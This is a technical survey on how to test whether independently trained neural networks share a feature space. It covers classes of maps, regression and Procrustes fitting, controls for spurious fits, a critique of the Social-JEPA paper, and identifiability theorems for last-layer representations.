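# Operator-theoretic approaches to identifying shared feature spaces across independently trained neural networks

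## What it would mean for two networks to share a feature space

A neural network processes an input in stages, called layers, and each layer represents the input as a long list of numbers. When researchers train two networks separately on similar data, the two lists for the same input usually look nothing alike. Yet a single matrix, fitted on examples, can often translate one network's lists into the other's. Researchers who take an operator-theoretic approach to shared feature spaces look for a transformation that fits well and also has properties they can state in advance and check, such as preserving all lengths and angles or agreeing with what each network computes next. An operator here is a linear map, often one that acts on functions instead of lists of numbers.

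### Paired activations and features

To compare two trained networks, we run both on the same n inputs and pick one layer in each. The first network's layer produces d1 numbers for each input, called its activation for that input. Stacking these activations as rows gives a matrix X with n rows and d1 columns. The second network gives a matrix Y with n rows and d2 columns. Row 7 of X and row 7 of Y come from the same input. This pairing of rows is the only link between the matrices, as the columns are not paired and d1 need not equal d2. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sets up the comparison this way and calls each matrix a representation. More generally, a representation is the map that takes any input to its activation at one layer of one network.

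Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, compares five autoencoders (networks that compress an image and then rebuild it), each trained separately on handwritten digits. The comparison uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. When the analysis was fitted to each network separately, the five plots of the digit clusters looked nearly the same. When it was fitted to the first network alone and then applied to all five, the plots for the other four were badly misaligned. This suggests that the networks' representations have a common shape in different coordinates, though the plots are an illustration more than a measurement because the leading components leave out most of a high-dimensional space.

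A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, such as a text being in French. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, so that the further an activation lies along the direction, the more of the property the input has. A layer's feature space is then its activation space together with the features encoded there. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) build on the hypothesis that features are directions, but doubt that it holds for every feature.

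Comparisons of language models usually use activations from the residual stream. In a transformer, the standard architecture for such models, the residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output. Layer l updates it as h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l)), where h(l) is the running total before layer l and F is the function that layer computes.

To find features in a network's activations, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model that rewrites an activation x as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a long list of coefficients, most of them zero, as f(x) = σ(xW + b), where σ is a simple nonlinear function. Its decoder rebuilds x by adding up the dictionary directions, each weighted by its coefficient. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from the activations. A steering vector is a direction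 added to the activations while the model runs to change its behaviour. Researchers commonly compute it by taking the mean activation on prompts that show the behaviour and subtracting the mean on prompts that do not.

### What counts as independent training

Two networks are independently trained if they start from separate random initialisations and share no weights, even if they are trained on the same data. Two fine-tunes of one base model are not independently trained, because they inherit their coordinates from that model, which is enough to explain a match between them.

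A network trained from a copy of another inherits much from the original. Maiorca describes experiments in which Frankle and colleagues copied a partly trained network and continued training the copies on differently ordered data. A straight line of low error connected the copies' final weights if the split came late enough, which was 3% of the way through training for one image classifier and 20% for a larger one. A fine-tuned model shares all of its base model's pretraining, so *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applies an SAE from a base model directly to its fine-tuned versions, without a map between them, citing earlier evidence that such transfer works well.

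Some studies of shared feature spaces include networks that were not trained independently. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) argues from more than 1,200 models that networks settle into shared subspaces regardless of initialisation, but 500 of those models are small adapters trained on top of one language model, Mistral-7B. Those adapters provide no evidence about separate initialisations, although the collections trained from scratch do. The dependence is milder in McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), where four of the five networks in the main group of toy transformers use the first network's trained input and output matrices, frozen in place. McCann did this to isolate the interior weights, and also trained five toy transformers with nothing in common and studied nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small public language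 model. Of McCann's groups, only the last two are strictly independent.

### Classes of map, from strict to free

Whether two representations match depends on which transformations we allow between them. Four points in the plane are enough to show how much this choice matters.

Suppose a two-neuron layer in a network maps four photographs (a large dog, a small dog, a large truck and a small truck) to the points (−2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). These are the corners of a rectangle centred on the origin. The horizontal direction separates dogs from trucks, and the vertical direction separates large from small. A two-neuron layer in a second network maps the same photographs to different points. The table shows which placements count as a match. Klabunde and colleagues define its first four classes.

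| Class of map | What it does to an activation x | Free numbers in d dimensions | Placements that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | reorders the coordinates | none, only a choice of ordering | the same rectangle, with or without its axes swapped |
| Orthogonal | xQ, where Q is a rotation or reflection | d(d − 1)/2 | the same rectangle at any tilt, or its mirror image |
| Invertible linear | xA, where A has an inverse | d² | any parallelogram centred on the origin |
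| Affine | xA + b | d² + d | any parallelogram anywhere |
| Arbitrary invertible | any one-to-one function | no limit | any four distinct points |

The four points have eight coordinates. An affine map of the plane has six free parameters, just enough to send any three points that do not lie on a line to any other three, so only the fourth photograph can fail to match. If it does match, we learn a little, namely that in both networks the step from small to large is the same for trucks as for dogs. A rotation of the plane has only its angle as a free parameter, and if a rotation matches all four points, then every distance and angle between them is the same in both networks. An arbitrary invertible map can always match four distinct points, so we learn nothing when it does.

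The same arithmetic applies to real networks. Klabunde and colleagues report an objection to the invertible linear class, which is that all full-rank representations count as equivalent when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs. With 512 neurons and 300 inputs, for example, a perfect linear match is almost guaranteed regardless of the data.

A second weakness of linear maps is that they can preserve information while changing the angles between features. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes this point in general. If Y = XA, a probe w on Y gives the same readings as the probe Aw on X, so the two representations hold the same information. But in the example, a linear map can tilt the large–small direction until it lies almost along the dog–truck direction. Showing that two networks arrange their features alike, and not merely that they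 encode the same ones, therefore requires a stricter class of maps.

If any smooth invertible map between two networks counts as evidence of a shared feature space, the test is too weak, even with infinitely many inputs. Bertalan, Dietrich and Kevrekidis (2020), in *Transformations between deep neural networks*, use a theorem of Whitney's. If the inputs vary along k underlying dimensions, then 2k + 1 generic smooth measurements are enough to tell all of them apart, and neurons can serve as the measurements. For inputs along a line segment, three neurons are enough. A smooth invertible map between two sufficiently wide networks therefore exists almost automatically, whether or not either has been trained.

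Any two subspaces of equal dimension are isomorphic as vector spaces, whatever the networks have learned. Calling them isomorphic is therefore informative only if the map must also preserve something beyond linear structure.

Much of the literature uses the class of orthogonal maps. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) calls this class a principled middle ground because it discards orientation and keeps distances. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), by Kornblith and colleagues, gives a reason based on training. When the initial weights come from a rotationally symmetric distribution, inserting a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of training trajectories unchanged, whereas inserting an arbitrary linear map would change it.

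Trained transformers have a related freedom. Karasan (2026) explains in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* that one can rotate the residual stream, compensate in the neighbouring weights, and get a model with exactly the same outputs. Any rotation works if the model normalises each activation only by its overall size (RMSNorm). If the model also subtracts the mean (LayerNorm), the rotation must keep the mean direction fixed. McCann notes that neurons inside a ReLU layer, which sets negative values to zero, can instead swap places or be rescaled by positive factors. The natural class of transformations therefore depends on where in the network one takes the activations.

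Because of these symmetries, a rotated copy of a network is, for practical purposes, the same network. Only empirical evidence can show whether two separately trained networks are even roughly rotated copies of each other.

No square matrix can map between layers of different widths, so the layers must first be given the same dimension. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) reduces each of five models to the same number of principal directions, then fits one rotation per model into a common space. Matching new inputs from one model to another was correct 77% to 99% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. This is a respectable result for maps limited to rotations, but it covers only the leading 100 directions of the final layer.

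### The proposal in its weaker and stronger forms

People mean different things when they say that two networks share a feature space, and some of these claims are stronger than others.

The weak form of the claim is that an affine map approximately converts one network's representations X into the other's representations Y, so that Y ≈ XA + b for some matrix A and vector b. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) state this in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* for language models with the same tokenizer and training data, and deliberately leave open how close the approximation must be.

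In a restricted form of the claim, a single map of a stated kind, usually a rotation, relates the two networks' activations, so that Y ≈ XQ. McCann claims this for pairs of networks that differ only in their random seed. An SAE trained on one copy of Pythia-70m reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess at their mean. After a single rotation, its explained variance came within 0.025 of its score on the copy it was trained on. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) makes a stronger claim about models trained to place images near their captions. It claims that one orthogonal map aligns both the images and the text, which leaves less room for an accidental fit. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) reports that two image models of equal width, pretrained on different datasets, have similar geometry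 in different coordinates. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) propose a weaker version, in which individual SAE features may differ between models but the spaces they span are similar up to rotation.

The strong form adds that the map must respect the networks' computations. Let F be the next layer of the first network and G the next layer of the second, and let T and T′ translate activations before and after that layer. The commuting condition is

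T′(F(x)) = G(T(x)),

so that computing and then translating gives the same result as translating and then computing. Chen, Zhou and Yan (2023), in *Going Beyond Neural Network Feature Similarity*, require invertible maps that do this at every layer, and they concede that simple ones are unlikely to exist between different networks.

If T and T′ fitted the data exactly, the condition would automatically hold on those inputs. Real fits leave some error, and the next layer may depend on exactly the part that the map gets wrong. A good fit on ordinary inputs also does not show that the condition holds for altered activations, as in steering.

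A shared feature space can also be defined algebraically. *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough* (2024) defines a morphism between networks by a commuting condition at every neuron, with the inputs and outputs held fixed. *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks* (2020), by Armenta and Jodoin, proves that networks related by an invertible morphism compute the same function. Two networks that disagree on even one input therefore cannot be isomorphic in this sense, and independently trained networks nearly always disagree somewhere. Only an approximate version of the strong form is viable for real pairs, and its proponents must specify how much disagreement they will tolerate.

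Operator-theoretic approaches are a family of proposals rather than a single theory, and the label has other uses. Naiman and Azencot, in *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks*, apply it to the dynamics of a single network through the Koopman operator, a linear object that describes how a nonlinear system evolves. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues for using operator theory, with operators built from a model's weights, to study how features are arranged relative to one another. *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (2023) comes closer to the strong form. It counts two systems as equivalent when a smooth invertible map carries the trajectories of one onto those of the other, but the systems it compares are training runs. Wang, Ge and colleagues, who compare transformers with a rival architecture called Mamba, describe universality as different networks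 implementing similar algorithms, which need not involve a map between activation spaces.

### Why interpretability researchers care

Researchers must relearn most of what they know about one model's internals when they study the next. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) call this a "transparency tax" in *Atlas-Alignment*: each new model, and each layer, needs its own SAE, feature labels and validation. If feature spaces correspond, researchers could label one model well and transfer its labels, probes and steering vectors to others. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that models converge on similar internal structure as they grow, supports this hope. Puri and colleagues run the same texts through a labelled model and a new one and fit a map between the activations, which they estimate cuts the cost of interpreting the new model by a factor of ten to a hundred. In their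 comparison, an orthogonal map did better than ordinary linear regression at finding features and steering, so the more restricted class of maps can be more useful in practice. The strength of correspondence needed depends on the tool. A probe only reads activations, so an accurate translation of them is enough. A steering vector acts through later layers, so those layers must respond to the translated direction as the original model's did.

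## Fitting a linear map between two networks, and what a good fit proves

Nearly every linear map in this literature comes from least squares, ridge regression or orthogonal Procrustes. All three compute the matrix from paired activations X and Y within seconds. Interpreting a good fit is harder, because several things other than a shared feature space can produce one.

### Least squares, ridge regression and Procrustes

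First subtract from each column of X and Y its mean, so that the offset b drops out. Least squares then picks the matrix A that minimises ‖Y − XA‖², where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. If X has more rows than columns and no redundant columns, the solution is

A = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

The usual score is the explained variance,

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XA‖² / ‖Y‖²,

which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the mean. On the data used for fitting, R² has a geometric meaning, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* spells out: it is the share of Y's variance that lies in the span of X's columns. An invertible linear change to X leaves that span alone and so leaves the score alone. The same change to Y can alter the score.

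When some columns of X are nearly redundant, small changes in the data can swing A wildly. Ridge regression steadies the map by adding a penalty λ‖A‖² on its size, which gives

A = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

The penalty shrinks the map most along directions in which X hardly varies. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the map with several values on part of the data and keeping the value that best predicts the rest. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that when the input dimensions vary equally and independently, a penalized fit with a well-chosen λ always predicts new data better than plain least squares.

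Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. It minimises ‖Y − XQ‖² subject to QᵀQ = I. The procedure is to form the cross-covariance XᵀY, take its singular value decomposition XᵀY = USVᵀ, and set

Q = UVᵀ.

The decomposition finds pairs of directions, one in each network, that vary together, and S lists how strongly each pair does so. Q maps each direction in the first network to its partner in the second but omits S, because a rotation cannot stretch the activations along any direction. A rotation also cannot change their overall size, so researchers commonly scale X and Y to the same total variance beforehand.

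Least squares and ridge work with networks of unequal width because A can be a rectangular d1 × d2 matrix. For Procrustes, we can pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros instead of reducing both networks to their leading principal components. Padding keeps the low-variance directions, which may be where the networks differ.

### How many inputs a fit needs

A perfect linear match stops being automatic once there are more inputs than neurons, but a good deal of spurious fit remains.

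Suppose d = 512 and n = 2,048, and let Y be noise unrelated to X. Each column of Y is a point in 2,048 dimensions, and the columns of X span a 512-dimensional subspace, so the fit captures about 512/2,048 = 0.25 of the variance by chance. On new inputs, the fitted map does worse than predicting the mean of Y. Hastie and colleagues restate a known result that, when γ = d/n is below 1, the extra error on new data approaches γ/(1 − γ) times the noise variance. Here that is one third, so the total error is 1.33 times the variance of Y and the held-out R² is −0.33.

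The table shows what their formulas give at other sample sizes, for noise and for a case where X linearly determines exactly half of Y's variance.

| Inputs (d = 512) | Noise, fitted data | Noise, new data | Half real, fitted data | Half real, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| 640 | 0.80 | −4.00 | 0.90 | −1.50 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 | 0.25 | −0.33 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
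| 5,120 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 51,200 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Held-out scores, by contrast, understate the true fit. With 1,024 inputs, a relation that truly explains half the variance scores zero on new data. Plain least squares predicts new data better than the mean does only if the true share of explained variance exceeds d/n. A poor held-out score from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that two networks differ, which is a good reason to use ridge regression. A rotation has about half as many free parameters, which reduces overfitting but doesn't eliminate it.

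The held-out inputs also have to differ substantially from the training inputs. If the test set contains the next frame of a training video or the next sentence of a training document, a map can score well without having captured anything general.

### When a few directions carry the score

Even an honest held-out R² can hide most of a representation. Let v_j be the j-th principal direction of Y and Ŷ the prediction. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, score each direction separately:

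R²_j = 1 − ‖(Y − Ŷ)v_j‖² / ‖Yv_j‖².

The ordinary R² is the average of the R² scores for the individual directions, weighted by each direction's share of the variance. If one direction out of 512 carries 90% of the variance, a map that recovers it perfectly but explains none of the variance in the other 511 has an ordinary R² of 0.90. The unweighted average would be about 0.002.

Other similarity measures can be even more lopsided. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two networks' patterns of similarity between inputs and needs no fitted map. If the other 511 directions share the remaining variance equally, CKA is above 0.999 in this example. The angle-based version of the Procrustes score that Cloos and colleagues use is about 0.80.

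Cloos and colleagues adjusted random noise step by step to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. On one dataset, CKA and unregularised regression both gave nearly perfect scores even though a decoder still read the task variable (whether the animal was attending to colour or motion) less accurately from the adjusted noise than from the recordings. Cross-validated ridge regression did not reliably prevent this mismatch.

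Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, applied direction-by-direction scoring to 20 copies of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, which they trained on the same images from different random seeds. For each of 36,596 principal components, they measured how well a cross-validated regression could predict it from each of the other copies. Most components scored near zero, and a small minority scored near one. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that separately trained networks share a whole feature space, but it is compatible with high pooled scores. A pooled R² mostly measures the large principal components, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* reports are similar across networks trained from different initialisations.

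A related measure comes from *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which compares models with brains. For each direction of the target that is reproducible across measurements, the measure computes how much of that direction lies in the subspace spanned by the predictions. Using only reproducible directions helps with brain recordings, where a low score on a small component may only reflect noise. Measurement noise cannot explain a low score between two deterministic networks.

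### Shuffled pairs, untrained networks and reversed fits

The simplest null baseline is to shuffle the rows of Y, refit the map and recompute the score. This breaks the pairing of inputs but keeps everything else about each network the same, so any remaining score is not due to a correspondence between them.

This control is especially important for methods whose chance level is well above zero. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, described each of 162 vision models by 50 dimensions whose values are never negative. Any two such dimensions overlap somewhat, even if they are unrelated. The researchers shuffled the order of the images to find the chance level and rescaled the scores accordingly. A dimension's agreement across models then ranged from almost zero to 0.54, while repeated runs of the analysis on a single model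 agreed at about 0.84.

A better fit on true pairs than on shuffled pairs shows only that both networks respond to the same inputs, which is also true of two networks with random weights. Chen and Bonner repeated their analysis on 20 untrained copies of ResNet-18 and found some components that all the copies shared, which they attribute to the statistics of natural images passing through random filters. The shared components of trained networks were much more predictable from human brain activity, so training had contributed something. In the study by Mahner and colleagues, by contrast, untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all scored near the floor. How much an untrained network shares evidently depends on the measure, so each study needs its own untrained control.

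Using an untrained network as a control can also mislead. One had seemed to match the early visual area V1 better than a trained network, but *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) traces that advantage to a normalisation convention. Trained and untrained networks need the same preprocessing for their scores to be comparable.

Finally, a fit in one direction can succeed for a trivial reason. If the second network's layer holds half of the first's features and nothing else, X predicts Y perfectly, but Y may predict X badly. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that a map from one network to another shows only that the first has the second's information about a task. Showing the converse requires a map in the other direction, so they use the lower of the two scores.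 Neuroscientists also test both directions. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) does so because a fitted map need not be invertible, and *Reverse Predictivity* (2025) reports a striking asymmetry between predicting neurons from a model and predicting the model's units from neurons.

### Social-JEPA: an isomorphism established by regression

*Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such fits to claim that separately trained image models develop a "geometric isomorphism". It describes the relation between their activations as an approximate isometry, meaning a map that approximately preserves distances. Its formal definition is weaker, requiring only an invertible matrix W that approximately converts one model's activations into the other's.

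Their models are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting the representation of a hidden part of an image from the visible part. The two models in each pair were trained separately on different views of the same things: toys photographed from opposite sides, driving scenes from different cameras on one car, or ImageNet photographs under two sets of random distortions. The researchers took a 384-number activation from the end of each model, rescaled every coordinate to unit variance, and fitted W by least squares, with a ridge penalty where needed. They scored W on held-out pairs of activations.

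| Condition | Held-out R² |
|---|---|
| Toys, 0° and 160° | 0.891 |
| Driving, front and rear cameras | 0.852 |
| Driving, front and side cameras | 0.838 |
| ImageNet, two sets of distortions | 0.873 |
| Toys, 30% of pairs mismatched | 0.692 |
| Toys, image patches shuffled | 0.720 |
| Toys, all pixels shuffled | 0.616 |

The first four scores are high and varied by less than 0.01 across random seeds. A map fitted under one set of conditions still scored 0.844 under shifted ones. This is good evidence that a linear map can translate between these models.

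The lower rows are more troubling. Shuffling the pixels destroys every object in the image, yet R² falls only to 0.616, slightly above the 0.611 that ordinary autoencoders scored on intact toys. Shuffled images keep their overall brightness and mix of greys, and both images in a pair have the same lighting, so a few crude variables like these may account for much of the fit. Zhang and colleagues say that alignment collapses under shuffling, which matches the steep fall in their measures of distances and nearest neighbours but not the smaller fall in R². The test with mismatched pairs cannot serve as a null baseline either, because 70% of the pairs were still correct. Zhang and colleagues did not test a full shuffle of the pairs or an untrained network.

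The ImageNet score is 0.873 in one table and 0.489 in another that compares training methods, with no explanation of the gap. MoCo v3, a rival method, scored 0.987 on the toys, so whatever produces linear agreement there is not specific to JEPAs. Scores for models of unequal width appear under the caption "example template", so they are not reliable evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also test whether W is safely invertible. Its condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its least, is 1.68 in the toy experiments, where a rotation would have exactly 1. This is the best evidence in the paper for something like an isometry. But the result is for rescaled activations, and rescaling the coordinates changes the angles between the original activations. The tables contain no score for an orthogonal fit, which would have tested for an isometry directly.

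The rank correlation of 0.872 between distances in the two models is another check on the quality of the fit. The researchers computed it after applying the inverse of W to the second model's activations, which would have undone any distortion W had introduced. Comparing distances in the two original spaces would have tested the stronger claim that their geometry is similar.

The paper also does not test whether the map is compatible with the models' computations, although a JEPA offers a natural way to do so. Each model has a predictor that uses the activation for the visible part to predict the hidden part, and one could check the commuting condition on these predictors.

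A practical test of W gave weak results. A linear probe trained on one model and converted with W for the other was 51.70% accurate, compared with 49.59% without conversion. If the two models used unrelated coordinates, the unconverted probe should have done far worse than the converted one. Probes trained directly on a model's own activations exceeded 85% in the paper's other experiments.

### What a well-controlled fit establishes

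A good fit does not show that two networks compute in the same way. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) tested this by using cross-validated ridge regression to predict the activations of a target network of known design from those of six candidate designs. One candidate always had the same design as the target, usually trained from a different seed. That candidate predicted best for most layers, but a different design predicted better for several layers of three targets. Someone relying on the scores would have concluded that ResNet-18, a strictly feedforward network, was closest to a network with recurrent connections.

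A fitted map can still carry specific directions between networks. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) altered training images so that one network's activations for each class shifted slightly along a secret direction. They then trained new networks from scratch on the altered data. Using unaltered held-out images, they fitted a least-squares map between the old and new activations. They used this map to express the new classifier's weights in the old network's coordinates, then checked whether the weights aligned with the secret directions. With 10% of the images altered, the weights of a network with a different architecture aligned so closely that chance would produce such a result about once in 10³³ trials. Networks trained on unaltered images showed nothing unusual. This is much stronger evidence than a high R², because the researchers chose the directions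 beforehand and knew exactly how alignment would be distributed by chance.

If a fit holds on new inputs, beats shuffled pairs and untrained networks, works in both directions, and recovers small components as well as large ones, it establishes that the information in each network is linearly recoverable from the other. This result depends on the kind of map allowed, as Almudévar and Ortega stress, and also on the inputs. If every text in the sample is in English, the activations barely vary along any direction that separates English from French, so the map along that direction depends more on the ridge penalty than on the data.

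## Why training might make two representations linearly related

Linear fits between separately trained networks succeed often enough to need an explanation. Identifiability theory, which studies how far a model's outputs determine its internals, provides a mathematical one for the last layer of a language model or classifier. If two such models make exactly the same predictions, an invertible matrix must relate their last-layer representations, even if their architectures and training differ.

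### Equal predictions force a linear relation

The theorem covers models that score each possible output y for an input x by a dot product. The network computes a vector f(x), its last-layer activation, and stores a vector g(y), called an unembedding, for each output. The score f(x)·g(y) is the logit of y, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all outputs y′.

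Most image classifiers have this form, and so do language models, whose outputs are tokens (words or pieces of words). Vectors are columns from here on, so matrices multiply them from the left.

If the last layer has M dimensions in both models, the diversity condition requires M outputs y whose vectors g0(y) = g(y) − g(y0) are linearly independent, where y0 is a fixed reference output. It also requires inputs whose activations vary in all M dimensions. A model can meet the condition only if it has more than M outputs. GPT-2 does, since its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is far larger than its number of dimensions.

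Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved linear identifiability for this family of models in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020). In the version given by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, one model must satisfy the diversity condition, and both must give every output the same probability for every input. Then there is an invertible matrix A with

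f(x) = A f′(x) and g0(y) = A⁻ᵀ g0′(y),

where the primes mark the second model and A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose.

The proof is short. Equal probabilities have equal logarithms, so

f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x) = f′(x)·g′(y) − log Z′(x),

where Z(x) and Z′(x) are the softmax denominators. Subtracting the same equation for y0 removes both denominators:

f(x)·g0(y) = f′(x)·g0′(y).

Let L be the matrix whose columns are the vectors g0(y) for M outputs, chosen so that these vectors are linearly independent, and let L′ be the corresponding matrix for the second model. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Since L is invertible, f(x) = A f′(x) with A = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ. The activations f(x) span all M dimensions, so A must have rank M and is therefore invertible. Substituting f = Af′ into the equation above gives f′(x)·Aᵀg0(y) = f′(x)·g0′(y) for every x, so Aᵀg0(y) = g0′(y).

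For example, let A = diag(2, 1/2), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. Suppose the second model has f′ = (1, 2) and g′ = (3, 1), with the reference output at zero. Its logit is 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. The first model then has f = (2, 1) and g = (1.5, 2), and its logit is also 2·1.5 + 1·2 = 5. The logits match because each coordinate of the unembedding is divided by the factor that multiplies the same coordinate of the activation. But the angles between activations change. If a second input has f′ = (2, 1), the angle between the two inputs' activations is 37° in the second model and 19° in the first. Equal predictions therefore guarantee that a linear map relates the two representations, but that map need not be a rotation.

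The proof also shows that the last-layer activation is just a linear function of the model's log-probabilities. The entries of Lᵀf(x) are the differences log p(y | x) − log p(y0 | x), which can be computed from the model's outputs. Models that make the same predictions therefore have the same last-layer activations up to a linear transformation. A linear match at the last layer is evidence that two models make the same predictions, but only weak evidence about how either model computes them.

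The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, and it requires both models to have the same number of dimensions and the same set of outputs. Nielsen and colleagues point to work by Marconato and colleagues that relaxes the diversity condition and could help with unequal dimensions. The most serious limit is that the models' predictions must be exactly equal, which almost never happens when models are trained separately.

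Two models would make equal predictions if both learned the true distribution of the data. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies this case, assuming that the true probabilities are a softmax of W*z, where z lists the hidden variables behind the data. The rank n′ of W* is the number of dimensions of z that matter for prediction. If the layer has at least n′ neurons, the part of the activation that affects the output is a linear function of z in every network that minimises the loss. Two such networks are therefore linearly related through z, even if their widths differ. With fewer than n′ neurons, the best network generally has to represent z nonlinearly. In simulations with n′ = 8, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one when the layer had fewer than 8 neurons, and both were near-perfect with 8 or more.

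Two networks that are too narrow could still have linearly related representations, since the identifiability theorem doesn't require correct predictions. But both networks would have to learn the same imperfect predictions, and Zhou and Klindt's result doesn't ensure that.

### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Whether models with nearly equal predictions have nearly linearly related representations depends on how we measure "nearly". The usual measure of how close two models' predictions are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over inputs of Σ p(y | x) log[p(y | x)/p′(y | x)]. It is zero only when the predictions are equal, and minimising the standard training loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the data's distribution. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while their representations are far from linearly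 related.

Their construction permutes the unembeddings. A simplified version needs only four classes in two dimensions. Every unembedding has length ρ. Every image's activation has length 1 and points in the direction of the image's class.

| Class | Direction in the first model | Direction in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | right | right |
| Dog | up | up |
| Ship | left | down |
| Truck | down | left |

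Both models give the correct class the highest probability and differ only in how they rank the wrong classes. For a picture of a cat, the first model gives "ship" a logit of −ρ and "truck" a logit of 0, and the second model does the reverse. At ρ = 3, both give the correct class a probability of 0.91, and the KL divergence between them is 0.13. At ρ = 9, the probability rises to 0.9998 and the divergence falls to 0.001.

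Meanwhile the activations have not changed. A linear map that leaves "right" and "up" unchanged must leave every vector in the plane unchanged, so it cannot also send "left" to "down". The best least-squares map between the two models explains exactly half the variance at every ρ.

The KL divergence barely reflects this difference because it weights each output by its probability, so outputs to which both models assign very low probability contribute almost nothing. The identifiability proof uses the log-probabilities of those outputs at full weight. Nielsen and colleagues simulated a similar pair of models and raised ρ from 3 to 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation, stayed at about 0.001. They also proved that two classifiers can both get arbitrarily close to zero loss on a dataset with one label per input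 and still have representations that no linear map relates. Low loss alone therefore cannot explain why linear fits succeed.

Something similar happens in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers with two-dimensional last layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Trucks always ended up next to automobiles, but their other neighbour was ships in one run and horses in another. These two runs had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), yet their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is not small, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but not the theorem's extreme case. Fitting ten classes into two dimensions also makes such rearrangements unusually likely.

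Nielsen and colleagues then built a distance between predictions that does bound how dissimilar the representations can be. For each output, they rescale both models' log-probabilities by their typical spread and measure how much the difference between the models varies across inputs. They repeat this with the roles of inputs and outputs exchanged, and the distance is the largest value they find. If it is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is their dimension and a dissimilarity of 0 is a perfect match. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires ε to be below 0.25 in two dimensions and below 0.0007 in 768. The two CIFAR-10 runs were about 1.55 apart by this measure.

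*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, the follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), uses a simpler distance, the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits after centring each model's logits to sum to zero for each input. A small logit distance guarantees a high canonical correlation, provided the logits vary appreciably in all M dimensions. In the four-class example, the logit distance is ρ√2, so it grows as the KL divergence shrinks.

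A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance if no probability falls below some floor τ. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. For a language model with 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million and the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the difference by distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-100, students trained to minimise KL divergence reached 48.0% accuracy and a mean canonical correlation of 0.52 with the teacher, compared with 49.3% and 0.76 for students trained to minimise squared logit distance. On synthetic bird images, linear probes for attributes such as crest colour did barely better than chance on the KL students, even though these students classified the birds well. Linear structure evidently depends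 on parts of the output that barely affect accuracy or KL divergence. Training does not directly push independent models to agree on those parts, so any agreement must come from the data, the architecture or which of the good solutions gradient descent reaches.

### Assumptions that give rotations or reach earlier layers

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, extend identifiability to earlier layers by tolerating some error. They call a representation ε-nearly identifiable up to a class of maps if, for any two networks that minimise the loss, some map in the class brings one network's activations within ε of the other's on essentially every input. Their theorem is about rigid maps (rotations, reflections and shifts).

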